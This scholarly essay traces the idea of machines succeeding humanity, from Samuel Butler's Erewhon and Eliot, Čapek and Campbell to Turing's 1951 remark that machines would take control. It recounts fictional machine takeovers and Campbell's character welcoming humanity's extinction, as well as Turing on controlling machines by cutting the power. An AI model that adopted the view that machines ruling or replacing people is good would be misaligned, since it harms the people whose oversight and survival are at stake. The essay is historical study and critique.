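# Machines as evolution's successors: the history of the idea from Samuel Butler to Turing and Good

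## What did Samuel Butler argue about machines, and did he mean it?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 that people were creating their own successors by improving their machines. Machines, he wrote, would replace humanity as the dominant beings on Earth. He returned to the subject in two more essays and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the mathematician Alan Turing cited in 1951 when he spoke of machines taking control. According to a common account, the idea began as warning and satire, and no one welcomed it until later.

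Samuel Butler's writings predict that machines will succeed humans, but they also contain a good deal of praise for the machines and a call to destroy them all. He later denied that he had believed the prediction. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish succession from replacement, or predicting either from endorsing it. A successor is a kind of being that takes over humanity's place as the dominant one on Earth, whether or not humans survive. Replacement is the narrower outcome in which machines carry on and humans die out or no longer matter. Someone can predict either outcome and dread it, or think it would be good or fitting and doubt that it will ever happen.

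### Natural selection and Gray's boats

Butler built his argument on Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which he got hold of soon after reaching New Zealand. In Darwin's theory, the members of a species vary slightly and tend to pass their variations on to their offspring. They produce far more young than can survive, so those whose variations help them to live and breed leave more descendants, and the helpful variations spread. Darwin called this process natural selection and argued that over immense periods it could turn one species into several.

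Butler understood Darwin's theory of natural selection well enough to teach it. His dialogue about it appeared in the Christchurch *Press* in December 1862 and is reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker explains the theory using the cats that European settlers had brought to the province. The cats multiplied by eating the quail. Once prey ran short, famine would kill the weaker and less cunning cats, and the rest would breed. Darwin came across the dialogue without knowing who had written it and sent it to an editor, probably in March 1863, praising "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory.

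By then Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Darwin's, had already compared evolution with technology in *Darwin on the Origin of Species*, his review of the *Origin* for the *Atlantic Monthly* in July 1860. Gray used boats as his example. When an owner fits a new rig or rudder to an old boat, the change corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender", their young would inherit such changes, as cattle do. Old boats wear out or sink, people choose the best sorts for each use and improve them further, and in time the first simple boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between go out of use. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical survey of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes the passage as perhaps the first published analogy of its kind.

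Gray wanted only to explain Darwin, and he went on to limit the comparison. He observed that steam power called for a new vessel on a new plan, which he likened to the separate creation of a species, and he saw no reason why both processes should not occur. He made no forecast about boats or sailors. Butler did not mention Gray in the 1863 letter or in his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, where he recounted how he came to write the book, so there is no sign that Gray influenced him. But Gray's "if" already points to the difficulty in Butler's argument, which is that boats do not breed and a person decides which ones to keep.

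### The letter of 1863

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius", Butler began by observing that machines had developed from the simple lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, far faster than animals or plants had ever changed. He proposed to treat machines as a new kingdom of life, the mechanical, which had followed the animal kingdom as the animal had followed the vegetable. He wrote that a naturalist who knew enough engineering could sort machines into genera and species and trace the links between them.

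Butler gave two examples. The first was the watch, which he said descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and is smaller than they were, just as some living vertebrates are smaller than their less highly organised early relatives. Clocks might one day die out, as the ancient reptiles did, and leave only the watch. The second was the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad, flat base there, so that a smoker could stand the hot bowl on a table without marking it. With disuse the base shrank to a useless bump, which is evidence of the pipe's ancestry, as a rudimentary organ is of an animal's.

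Butler argued that "subservience to the use of man" plays the role for machines that natural selection plays for living things. People keep and copy the designs that serve them and abandon the rest. He added in a footnote that this process works faster than natural selection but less reliably, and he thought its speed explained why useless organs are rarer in machines than in animals.

Butler wrote that people often debated what sort of creature would succeed man, and his answer was the machine. Its makers were adding daily to its power to regulate itself, and this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He praised these future machines lavishly. They would feel no envy, greed or guilt, their minds would be perpetually calm, and people would look up to them as the height of everything a wise and good person could hope to become. Humans would be to machines what horses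 and dogs were to humans, and would be "probably better off" under machine rule than in their present wild state. In Butler's account, the human race would survive the succession and even improve.

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would still need people to feed them, mend them and bring their young into the world. The letter is inconsistent about the last of these tasks. Butler first says that humans will always do it, but a few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, because human interest lies in that direction and machinery already helps to make machinery. (*Babbage Meets Darwin* records that Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had earlier called machines making machines a cause for "awful" speculation in an 1844 novel.) If machines could reproduce without help, Butler would lose much of his reason for expecting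 kindness, but he did not draw that conclusion.

Butler changed direction in the last paragraphs. He wrote that more people every day were spending their lives tending machines like slaves, and that the machines' supremacy was only a matter of time. He called for "war to the death" to begin at once and for every machine of every sort to be destroyed. He argued that anyone who called this impossible would only prove that the servitude had started. He never answered his own earlier claim that people would be better off as pets.

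### Limbs or rivals

In July 1865 Butler published an attack on his own letter in the *Press*. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study"), he called it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent" who had treated machines as animals and foreseen their triumph. He argued that chance and change over millions of years had shaped the limbs of the lower animals, while humans alone added limbs to themselves by forethought. This began when some wise monkey learned to carry a stick, which helped it to walk upright and later served as a weapon and a lever. Man, in Butler's account, had become a "machinate mammal" whose umbrella was an organ, who kept his memory in his pocket-book, and for whom a railway train was a foot that five hundred people could own at once. Butler concluded, not quite seriously, that the rich were a more highly organised variety of human than the poor, since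 they commanded more limbs.

If machines are limbs, a better engine extends human powers and is neither a rival nor a successor. Yet this view rests on the same facts as the 1863 letter: people make machines, machines change how people live, and neither would do well without the other. The two essays differ over whether the engine and the engineer count as one organism or two, and Butler offered no observation that would settle the question.

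Butler had not simply changed his mind, since he published both views within a single month, on opposite sides of the world. He later recorded that "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of the 1863 letter, came out in the London paper *The Reasoner* on 1 July 1865.

He put both into *Erewhon* as well. The narrator discovers a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery, and he translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded it to do so. The translation begins with the unnamed Erewhonian author's argument that machines might become conscious. Consciousness arose on earth, he says, though anyone who had seen the planet when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have sworn that it never could. He then offers a dilemma. If actions that look purely mechanical, such as a potato sending its shoots across a dark cellar towards the window, already contain some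 consciousness, the higher machines have the germs of it too. If they do not, conscious humans descend from things that had none, and conscious machines may do the same. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any machine that now exists.

In *The Machines*, the chapter that follows, the treatise also deals with the gap Butler had left open in 1863, the objection that machines have no reproductive system because people have to make them. The author replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it cannot reproduce without the humble bee. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. Nor does a steam engine have to produce another steam engine, since most ants and bees never breed either and leave the work to a fertile class. The author calls a complicated machine "a city or society", in which each part has its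 own special breeders and assembling the parts is another department of the same reproductive system.

This argument is the most original thing in the three chapters. It considers industry as a whole rather than the single machine, and at that scale it is no longer absurd to say that machines produce machines. It still ties machines to people, though, by treating people as part of the machines' reproductive system, much as "Lucubratio Ebria" treated machines as part of the human body.

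### Who does the selecting?

Darwin's three steps fit Butler's machines unevenly. Machines vary, although designers introduce the variations on purpose. They have a kind of inheritance if copying a design counts, and the clover argument makes a fair case that it should. Selection is the main weakness. People select machines for their own ends, so the proper comparison is with livestock breeding. Darwin contrasted the breeder, who selects for his own good, with natural selection, which favours what is good for the creature. Breeding sheep for wool has given them no more power over people. If machines develop through selection by human use, one would expect them to keep getting better at serving people.

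Butler acknowledged this difficulty in *The Machines*, where an imagined objector says that machines exist because they serve human wants, that a machine dies out when it stops being useful, and that the steam engine is only a more economical kind of horse. One of the Erewhonian author's two replies is that the servant becomes the master by degrees too small to notice. He says that if people lost every machine, and all knowledge of how to make them, the human race would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few stragglers.

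His other reply concerns competition among people. Machines cannot struggle for existence, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Whoever fails to adopt and improve the best machinery falls behind his rivals, and perhaps dies. People still choose, but under pressure that rewards material gain. In this sense the machines prey on a human weakness, the preference for material over spiritual interests. The author also imagines the reverse, with man as a parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

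Butler's argument from competition is much stronger than his argument from dependence. Dependence alone proves little, since people depend on wheat and wheat does not govern them. Competition explains why people might keep improving machines that many of them would rather do without, because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind. But it does not show that machines would rule. Human choices may add up to a result that no one wanted even if machines have no purposes of their own and no means of selecting one another. Butler needed at least one of these for machines to be true successors, and he supported both only with analogies and the prospect of many thousands of years of improvement.

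The 1863 promise of a comfortable life under the machines reappears in nearly the same words in the concluding chapter of *The Machines*, but there it is made by people who "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". They add that it would be folly to refuse a benefit merely because somebody else gains more by it. Their argument comes close to endorsing life under the machines, and Butler had written it down by 1872, even if only for his Erewhonian author to reject.

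The rejection of the machines is oddly weak. Butler's fictional author says that the thought of anything surpassing his race horrifies him as much as the thought of having ancestors who were not human. If he believed in such ancestors, he would lose all self-respect. Butler did believe in them, and so did many of his readers, so the final reason he gave for resisting the machines was a prejudice that Darwin's admirers had already given up.

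The Erewhonians nevertheless destroy their machines. The treatise calls for destroying every invention of the last three hundred years, but after a long dispute over a mangle popular with washerwomen, the country settles on 271 years. Civil wars then nearly ruin it. Only one writer makes a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He uses the argument of "Lucubratio Ebria" that machines are extra limbs, so a spade lengthens a man's forearm. His one serious fear is that machines will shelter the physically weak from competition until the human body becomes vestigial.

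### What Butler said he was aiming at

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* took these chapters for an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. Butler denied this within weeks, writing to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the supplanting of the human race by machines was an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", then put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition plausible. His intended target, he wrote, was the book "Butler's analogy". Later commentators have disagreed over whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

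The letter's editors identify Samuel Butler's target as Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which drew a parallel between God's government as the Bible describes it and the principles observable in nature, as part of an argument that God had created both. If they are right, the satire imitates that kind of reasoning by arguing that a steam engine must be the beginning of a new form of life because it takes in food, burns it with air and has a pulse. It implies that a theologian who draws a large conclusion from a few resemblances reasons just as badly. Butler told Darwin that he had concealed his aim because the novel already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and because an explanation would have spoiled both the plausibility and the fun.

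The preface to the second edition, published that July, was more guarded. Butler regretted the reviewers' mistake and professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He was surprised that nobody had guessed which book his "specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at, and he declined to name it. Butler wrote to Darwin on 30 May that the preface set the record straight about his "having intended no villainy by the machines".

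Butler wanted Darwin's good opinion, which gave him a motive for saying all this, and he had visited Darwin on 19 May, between the two letters. But earlier evidence supports his denial that he was ridiculing Darwin. He had defended the theory in a printed dialogue before he published anything about machines. In 1865 he told Darwin that the *Origin* had "thoroughly fascinated" him, and that a contemptuous reply to the dialogue, which he believed the Bishop of Wellington had written, had made him "really exceedingly angry". Butler did turn against Darwin's account of evolution later in the 1870s, and readers who know this may read into the machine chapters a hostility he did not yet feel.

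There is less evidence for Samuel Butler's claim about Joseph Butler. Nothing in the 1863 letter suggests that it was aimed at the *Analogy*, and he named the *Analogy* as the target only of the version in *Erewhon*.

Calling the argument "mere fun" is probably also too simple. Butler rewrote the piece twice over nine years. He later recalled that he had reached the idea by seriously asking whether living things might be only very complicated machines, in which case a machine might become complicated enough to count as alive. He also recalled that he had believed more in the idea of machines as limbs than in the idea of machines as rivals, and that he gave the second idea more room in the novel partly because it was more amusing.

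There is better evidence that Butler meant the limb essay, even though its narrator drinks whisky. In a covering letter printed beside *Darwin among the Machines* in his *Note-Books*, Butler said of an essay, clearly "Lucubratio Ebria", that he had written hardly a sentence without deliberation and that "it was done upon tea, not upon whiskey". In 1901 he traced *Life and Habit* (1877), his theory of heredity as a form of unconscious memory, back to the same view of machines, and he still thought the theory sound. He misremembered dates, placing the limb essay shortly after the 1863 letter when it came two years later, but his recollections of what he believed are consistent. He did not expect machines to rule, and he seems to have wanted neither their victory nor their destruction. Readers could easily adopt the forecast without the joke, and Butler came to think that the novelist George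 Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon* in a book of 1879.

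## How did writers between Butler and Turing judge replacement by machines?

Between *Erewhon* in 1872 and Turing's remarks of 1951, novelists, pulp-magazine writers and one eminent scientist took up Butler's forecast that machines would replace humans, which he had half disowned. Most of them dreaded the prospect. But in August 1932, an American magazine printed a story in which one of the last two men alive decides that humanity's end is for the best. Warnings had appeared for decades before that story and continued after it.

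### Successors that feel nothing

*Shadows of the Coming Race*, a chapter of George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), presents an argument between an imaginary scholar, who narrates, and his optimistic friend Trost. Trost likes to promise that machinery will soon do all the disagreeable work, and the scholar wonders where that will stop. The scholar has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones. He has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions, and he expects someone to improve it into one that finds true premises. He asks whether the creatures that will "transcend and finally supersede us" will be made of steel.

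Trost answers that machines are limbs, "extensions of the human organism". They need people to build and feed them, and "When we cease, they cease." The narrator replies that Trost also expects better machines to need less and less tending. The narrator imagines, eventually, a machine that finds its own material, repairs itself and reproduces by splitting or budding. Natural selection would then drive out people, who would already be in decline. Most would be flabby from having nothing to do, and the clever few would be worn out from trying to follow the machines' discoveries.

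Eliot's version avoids the main weakness in Butler's argument, because a machine that feeds and copies itself no longer depends on people choosing to keep it. Her narrator says only that people might design such a machine, or might produce it by accident because every new device introduces more conditions than its inventor foresaw.

Her larger addition to the idea is that the successors are not conscious. The narrator imagines a parliament of machines in which one honourable instrument discharges a current at another, "entirely without animosity", and sound decisions follow mechanically. He ends by imagining a planet full of beings that do things as intricate as human speech but feel nothing, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

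Eliot did not mean this as a forecast. Her narrator mockingly lists the removal of noisy, self-important humans among the advantages, and when Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the narrator replies, "Nobody really holds them." But Eliot had a serious question in view. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that her partner, George Henry Lewes, had written about whether animals are machines and in what sense feeling acts on the body. If feeling does nothing, a machine could do all that a person does without it, and natural selection would not act to preserve it. The narrator's silent planet follows from the view that consciousness is "an idle parasite". A reader who recoils from that planet can reject the view, or accept it and conclude that consciousness matters for some reason other than usefulness.

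Trost's second answer is that machines will free people for higher thought and open up more work than many generations could finish. He never explains why machines could not do the higher thinking too.

### Machines that breed without people

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, had already worked out how a machine might learn and evolve. In "Ye Machine", a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, he imagined a device full of wheels that would learn to associate one thing with another. When two wheels happened to turn together, the machine would join them with a loose band, which would tighten with each repetition until turning one wheel turned the other.

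Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself. Its offspring would differ slightly by accident, and those best at finding fuel would run longest, so natural selection would operate by purely mechanical means. He thought this selection might even give machines sympathy and a moral character. A very powerful machine might discover laws unknown to people and dig its own coal. But Marshall was studying how far mechanism could explain the mind, and he believed that human minds involved self-consciousness as well as mechanism. He did not predict that machines would take over, so he neither welcomed nor feared the prospect.

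W. Grove, an almost forgotten novelist, portrayed replacement by machines as a full-scale catastrophe. Tim Taylor's *When Victorian Locomotives Came to Life* (2026) describes two of Grove's books. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888), an inventor builds a locomotive that needs no driver and gathers its own fuel and water. It starts to recognise danger and to resist anyone who interferes with it. *The Wreck of a World* (1890) takes place in an imagined 1948, when engineers in Dakota have improved their locomotives until they can supply and repair themselves with very little help. The machines then become able to build more of their own kind. Later generations leave the rails, travel overland and finally cross the sea, while civilisation collapses and the survivors dwindle. In Taylor's account, no gain offsets the disaster.

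E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is also a warning, but no successor to humanity appears in it. People live underground, physically feeble, and a worldwide Machine meets all their bodily needs. When its self-mending apparatus breaks down, the Machine fails and the people who depend on it die. In *Erewhon*, by contrast, human dependence on machines leads towards machine rule.

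The British writer S. Fowler Wright returned to outright replacement in "Automata", which *Weird Tales* published in 1929. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the chapter after *Babbage Meets Darwin* in the same history, Wright's machines stop needing people to service them, begin to reproduce and learn to design their own offspring, and the human race dies out. Wright treats this as the next stage of evolution. In the story, only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery, and the conditions for making more, could have prevented it.

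Wright warns that nobody could see what was coming. People in awe of a machine that made newspapers or needles could no more imagine what would follow than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could imagine a cathedral dome. The comparison is odd for a warning about human extinction, because it makes what comes later much grander than what came before.

### The heirs in *R.U.R.*

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play that gave English the word "robot", the robots are made of artificial flesh and look like people. A factory turns them out by the million as cheap workers without feelings. One of the factory's scientists experiments with giving some of them more human feelings, and people arm robots as soldiers. Meanwhile, human births stop almost everywhere for unexplained reasons. The robots rise up and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder.

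The victorious robots soon find that they are dying out too. The formula for their living material has burned, and their machines produce only lumps of flesh. They beg Alquist for help and appeal to their ancestry. One tells him that "people are our fathers", and another asks to inherit what people left behind, but Alquist answers that people left them nothing. At this point in the play, descent from humans does not count in the robots' favor. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, they say they wanted to be like people, and that history books show this means dominating and murdering.

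Alquist changes his mind because of two robots, Primus and Helena, whom he overhears laughing together. He tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each offers to die in place of the other. He sends them away as a new Adam and Eve. In the last speech Čapek gives him, Alquist says that "only we have perished" and rejoices that life will begin again from love, even though human towns, factories, art and ideas will come to mean nothing.

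Čapek did not welcome the takeover. *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, in The MIT Press Reader, quotes him telling a London weekly that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." The Czech novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, reads the play as a warning against Domin, the factory director who wants to abolish drudgery by remaking the world. Klíma thinks Čapek sympathizes with Alquist, who would rather lay a single brick than make grand plans. The ending's hope rests on two robots who can love, and Alquist accepts them because they no longer behave like machines.

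Early English-speaking audiences may have missed some of this, because an early English acting text of *R.U.R.* stops at the words "Adam—Eve" and leaves out the final speech. According to Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022), the general view is that the English versions adapted the play rather freely.

### Becoming a machine, or leaving the world to one

J. D. Bernal, a British pioneer of crystallography, published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929, the same year as "Automata". He argued that the human body and mind would eventually limit what people could achieve, and that people who had replaced much of their bodies with machinery would then have the advantage. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he wrote, and he thought mechanical man would continue evolution despite appearing to break with it.

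Bernal connected this with life in space. He imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people and able to build more globes. Someone who had shed most of his body and needed little oxygen would be better suited to such a life. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal called the result "virtually a new species or several new species" and thought the scheme, or something like it, had about an even chance of happening. A New Zealand newspaper of the time, now in the Papers Past archive, reported that he was prepared to change man "out of all recognition".

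Bernal welcomed a successor to ordinary humanity but did not endorse replacement by a separate race of machines. In his scheme, people turn themselves into mechanical beings. He expected artificial life to remain "ancillary to human activity" and to evolve freely only in experiments. He also thought that humanity might divide, with one branch following technology and the other a natural life. His position resembles Butler's view of machines as limbs, except that Butler's limbs included tools a person could put down, such as an umbrella.

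*new man*, a later critique, calls the claim about a dead end "balderdash" and points out that, by Bernal's own admission, ordinary people could control flexible machinery just as easily as his transformed people could. If so, the body's limits are a reason to build better tools but do not require anyone to give up the body.

In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (*Amazing Stories*, 1932), machines outlive humanity, and one of them, F-2, narrates the story. By 2500 the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to about two million, and most people are "quite useless" because machines do all the productive work. A few human scientists still work well with the machines, because people can leap to an idea and machines can reason towards it step by step. Then aliens invade and sweep the Earth with a beam that kills all living things. The machines fight back by designing better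 machines, which design better ones in turn, until a being of pure force sends the invaders home.

Two scientists, Roal and Trest, survive for a while under a shield. Roal consoles himself that the machines are "the children of men", with better bodies that are free from sickness and decay, and that they can advance overnight where human evolution took thousands of years. He says humanity was always a parasite, living first on plants and then on its own machines. "Man is gone, and it is better," he tells Trest. F-2 promises to carry on in humanity's name and complete its dreams. No character argues against Roal, and Campbell adds a closing note, apparently from whoever received F-2's record, which agrees that machines "are indeed better than man".

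The plot makes the conclusion easy to accept. Human numbers have already collapsed, the aliens do all the killing, and the machines do all they can to save the people they serve, so nobody has to choose between humans and machines. But the first being of pure force that F-2 creates calls its maker inefficient and immediately attacks it. F-2 destroys it and makes a second, which is benign. Evidently, a friendly maker can't be sure that its creation will be friendly. F-2's own kind later dies out too, as "poor and inefficient", so Roal's standard would justify replacing each generation of machines as readily as it justified replacing people.

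Campbell took a darker view three years later in "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart. A humanlike race on another planet builds a thinking machine and has it improve itself, and it eventually supplies all their needs. They lose their intelligence, their manners and their ability to look after themselves, and they worship the machine as a god. The machine concludes that its presence is harming them and leaves. Campbell attributes their decline to comfort, and the machine neither conquers nor replaces them.

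Other magazine writers were just as divided. In Henry Hasse's "He Who Shrank" (1936), runaway machines drive their makers off a planet, and the narrator fears that the machines may eventually occupy every planet in the universe. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), robots visit a dead Earth and discover that humans designed their ancestors. *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of the history cited above, groups Williams with Čapek and Campbell as writers who saw machine heirs as extending humanity's reach beyond its extinction.

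### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Descent, continued progress and a better body do not settle Eliot's question, because an unconscious machine could come from human hands, carry on human projects and never fall ill. If the machine felt nothing, Roal could take comfort only in knowing that a great deal of activity would continue.

Campbell assumes that his machines have feelings. They live "very happily, and contentedly", and F-2 remembers Roal and Trest as friends. Yet Roal does not mention the machines' happiness when he explains why humanity's end is for the better. Every reason he gives would apply equally to the silent planet in Eliot's chapter.

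Čapek comes closer to answering whether the machines feel anything, because Alquist blesses only the robots who show love. The other robots also tell him that pain and horror have given them a soul. But Alquist can judge only by tears, laughter and self-sacrifice, and Eliot had imagined beings that reproduce the outward effects of human language without feeling anything. Bernal's scheme is least open to this doubt because it starts with conscious people, though replacing each part of a person with machinery could raise the question again.

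An admirer of the machines could reply that consciousness must serve some function in humans, and that anything able to match human abilities would probably need it too. That is a reasonable objection to Eliot's scenario, which depends on consciousness having no function. But it shows at most that successors are likely to be conscious, and anyone who makes it concedes, as Campbell's Roal does not, that their right to humanity's place depends on being conscious.

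### Who had read whom?

Forster's debt to Butler is the clearest, because he acknowledged it. In an essay on a book that had influenced him, he praised Butler as "a master of the oblique". Winston Churchill referred to *R.U.R.* in "Fifty Years Hence", his 1931 essay on the future.

Whether Eliot drew on Butler is harder to settle. Butler's suspicion that she had copied him may have come from a letter by his friend Eliza Savage. Like *Erewhon*, Eliot's chapter contains both the idea of machines superseding people and the reply that machines are only limbs. But she had read Darwin's *Origin* within days of its publication, and she knew Darwin and the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer personally. Her title refers to *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton, and many readers had taken the anonymous first edition of *Erewhon* for its sequel. *Babbage Meets Darwin*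 concludes that she could have reached the idea on her own, but that a deliberate allusion to *Erewhon* is possible and perhaps likely.

Marshall can hardly have influenced the later writers, since "Ye Machine" was not published until 1994. The only sign that Butler influenced Grove, Wright, Bernal and Campbell is that their ideas resemble his. Each could have started, as Butler did, from Darwin's theory and the rapid improvement of the machines around them.

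## What did Turing mean when he said machines would take control?

In two talks in 1951, Alan Turing said that machines might come to think better than people, and in one of them he added that they would eventually take control. He understood such machines far better than Butler or the novelists had. In 1936 he had described a universal machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given suitable instructions, and by 1951 he was using one of the first electronic computers, at the University of Manchester. He also liked to joke, and scholars disagree about how serious he was about machines taking control.

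### The two talks of 1951

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing disputed the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for them. He gave the talk in about 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme, according to Copeland (2004) in *The Essential Turing*. Turing described a machine that would learn from experience. It would record every remark it heard or made and every move in its games, index these records to find earlier situations like the present one, and favour choices that had turned out well before. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

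Turing then asked his audience to suppose that such machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, since people would have plenty to do in keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard. Copeland's text includes a handwritten addition about "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", which recalls the exhausted clever few in Eliot's chapter. Turing thought machine thinking would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He ended the talk by saying that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon".

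The "therefore" is the weak point in Turing's argument, because he gave reasons to think that machines would become cleverer than people but none to think that they would want to rule or have the means to. The machine pupil he had just described has no hands or feet and spends most of its time playing chess, Go and perhaps bridge. Its only desires come from the schoolmaster's keys and from whatever it has learned to associate with them. Butler's Erewhonian author had argued that people would hand over power gradually, through dependence on machines and competition with one another. Turing may have meant to borrow that argument when he cited the novel, though he did not say so.

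Turing was more guarded in "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated in July. Most of the talk, which Copeland reprints, concerns universality. Turing argued that a digital computer can imitate any calculating machine, so if the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a large enough computer with the right programme could imitate it. He admitted that nobody knew how to write the programme. He also mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics makes the calculation impossible even in theory.

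Near the end, Turing turned to people who reject thinking machines simply because they dislike the idea. He said that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", people would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might in theory supersede humanity too, but people no longer worry about this because they have lived with these animals for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

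Turing gave much shorter dates for lesser achievements. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years a computer could often pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine could do so with no questions barred. The millennium is best read as an outer limit. The talk in which he mentioned it also does not predict that machines will rule, because Turing's point about the power switch is that people might stay in charge and still feel humiliated.

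### Masters, rivals and heads in the sand

Turing had been working towards his 1951 remarks since February 1947, when he lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who would plan its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards, repair it and gather its data. Butler had called machines the limbs of people, and Turing reversed the comparison by saying the servants would take the place of the machine's limbs. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would do the servants' work, and the masters would become replaceable because once any technique became routine, someone could write instructions for the machine to carry it out.

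Turing added that the masters might refuse to let this happen, and might surround their work with mystery and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish". He called this "a very real danger". So in 1947 he used "danger" to mean that people would hold the machines back, but by May 1951 he was using it for the chance that machines would surpass people.

He widened the argument in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for the Laboratory in 1948. One reason people denied that machines could be intelligent, he wrote, was that they were unwilling to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals. Intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone and had more to lose. Everyone who did admit the possibility agreed that it would be very disagreeable. Turing thought it would also be disagreeable if another animal species superseded humanity, and he called the theoretical possibility of this "indisputable".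 The pig and the rat of 1951 come from this passage. He also listed a religious belief that building such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after the Greek myth of Prometheus stealing fire from the gods. He called both objections purely emotional and said they needed no refutation, but he conceded that anyone who felt their force, apparently including himself, was bound to be uneasy about the project for the present.

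Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the first of these objections "heads in the sand". The objection is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so one should hope and believe that they cannot. He thought it affected most people who considered the question, because people like to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing "his commanding position". He did not think it worth refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls, presumably because a displaced human might then come back as a machine. His reply is logically sound, since a dreadful outcome may still be possible, but it gives nobody a reason to dread that outcome less.

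### How to bring up a machine

The 1950 article also contains Turing's closest link between machines and evolution. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine by teleprinter and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that a machine would need a store of about a billion binary digits to play well. Sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of programme a day would need fifty years to fill that store, even if they discarded none of their work.

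Turing therefore suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another to see whether it did better. Turing compared this procedure with evolution term by term:

| Developing a child machine | Evolution |
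|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the child machine | Mutation |
| Judgment of the experimenter | Natural selection |

Turing expected the process to be faster than evolution for two reasons. The survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", whereas an experimenter can compare two machines directly. The experimenter also does not have to wait for a chance improvement, because if he can trace the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will fix it. Butler had written in 1863 that selection by human use works faster than natural selection, and Turing's reasons explain why it might.

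But the last row of the table raises Butler's difficulty again, which is that people who do the selecting should get machines that suit them. Two of Turing's claims weaken this expectation. He said that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, so the experimenter would be choosing machines by their behaviour without understanding what produced it. He also expected that machines would before long modify their own programmes to achieve some purpose more effectively. Together these claims make it less certain that people would keep getting what they meant to select, though neither shows that machines would acquire purposes of their own.

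Turing had little experimental support for any of this. In 1948 he described a machine, worked out on paper, that made tentative choices at random. A pleasure signal fixed these choices and a pain signal cancelled them. He trained one version until it could act as a universal machine, but he found the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike teaching a child. Two years later he wrote that he had taught a child machine a few things, but that his method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

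### What Turing knew of Butler

Forster had acknowledged his debt to Butler, and Turing's writings also contain evidence of one. He cited *Erewhon* in 1951 and had already listed it in the bibliography of his 1950 article, with the numbers of the three chapters that make up "The Book of the Machines". He never mentions Butler in the article's text. He dated the novel 1865, seven years too early, so he may have been working from memory.

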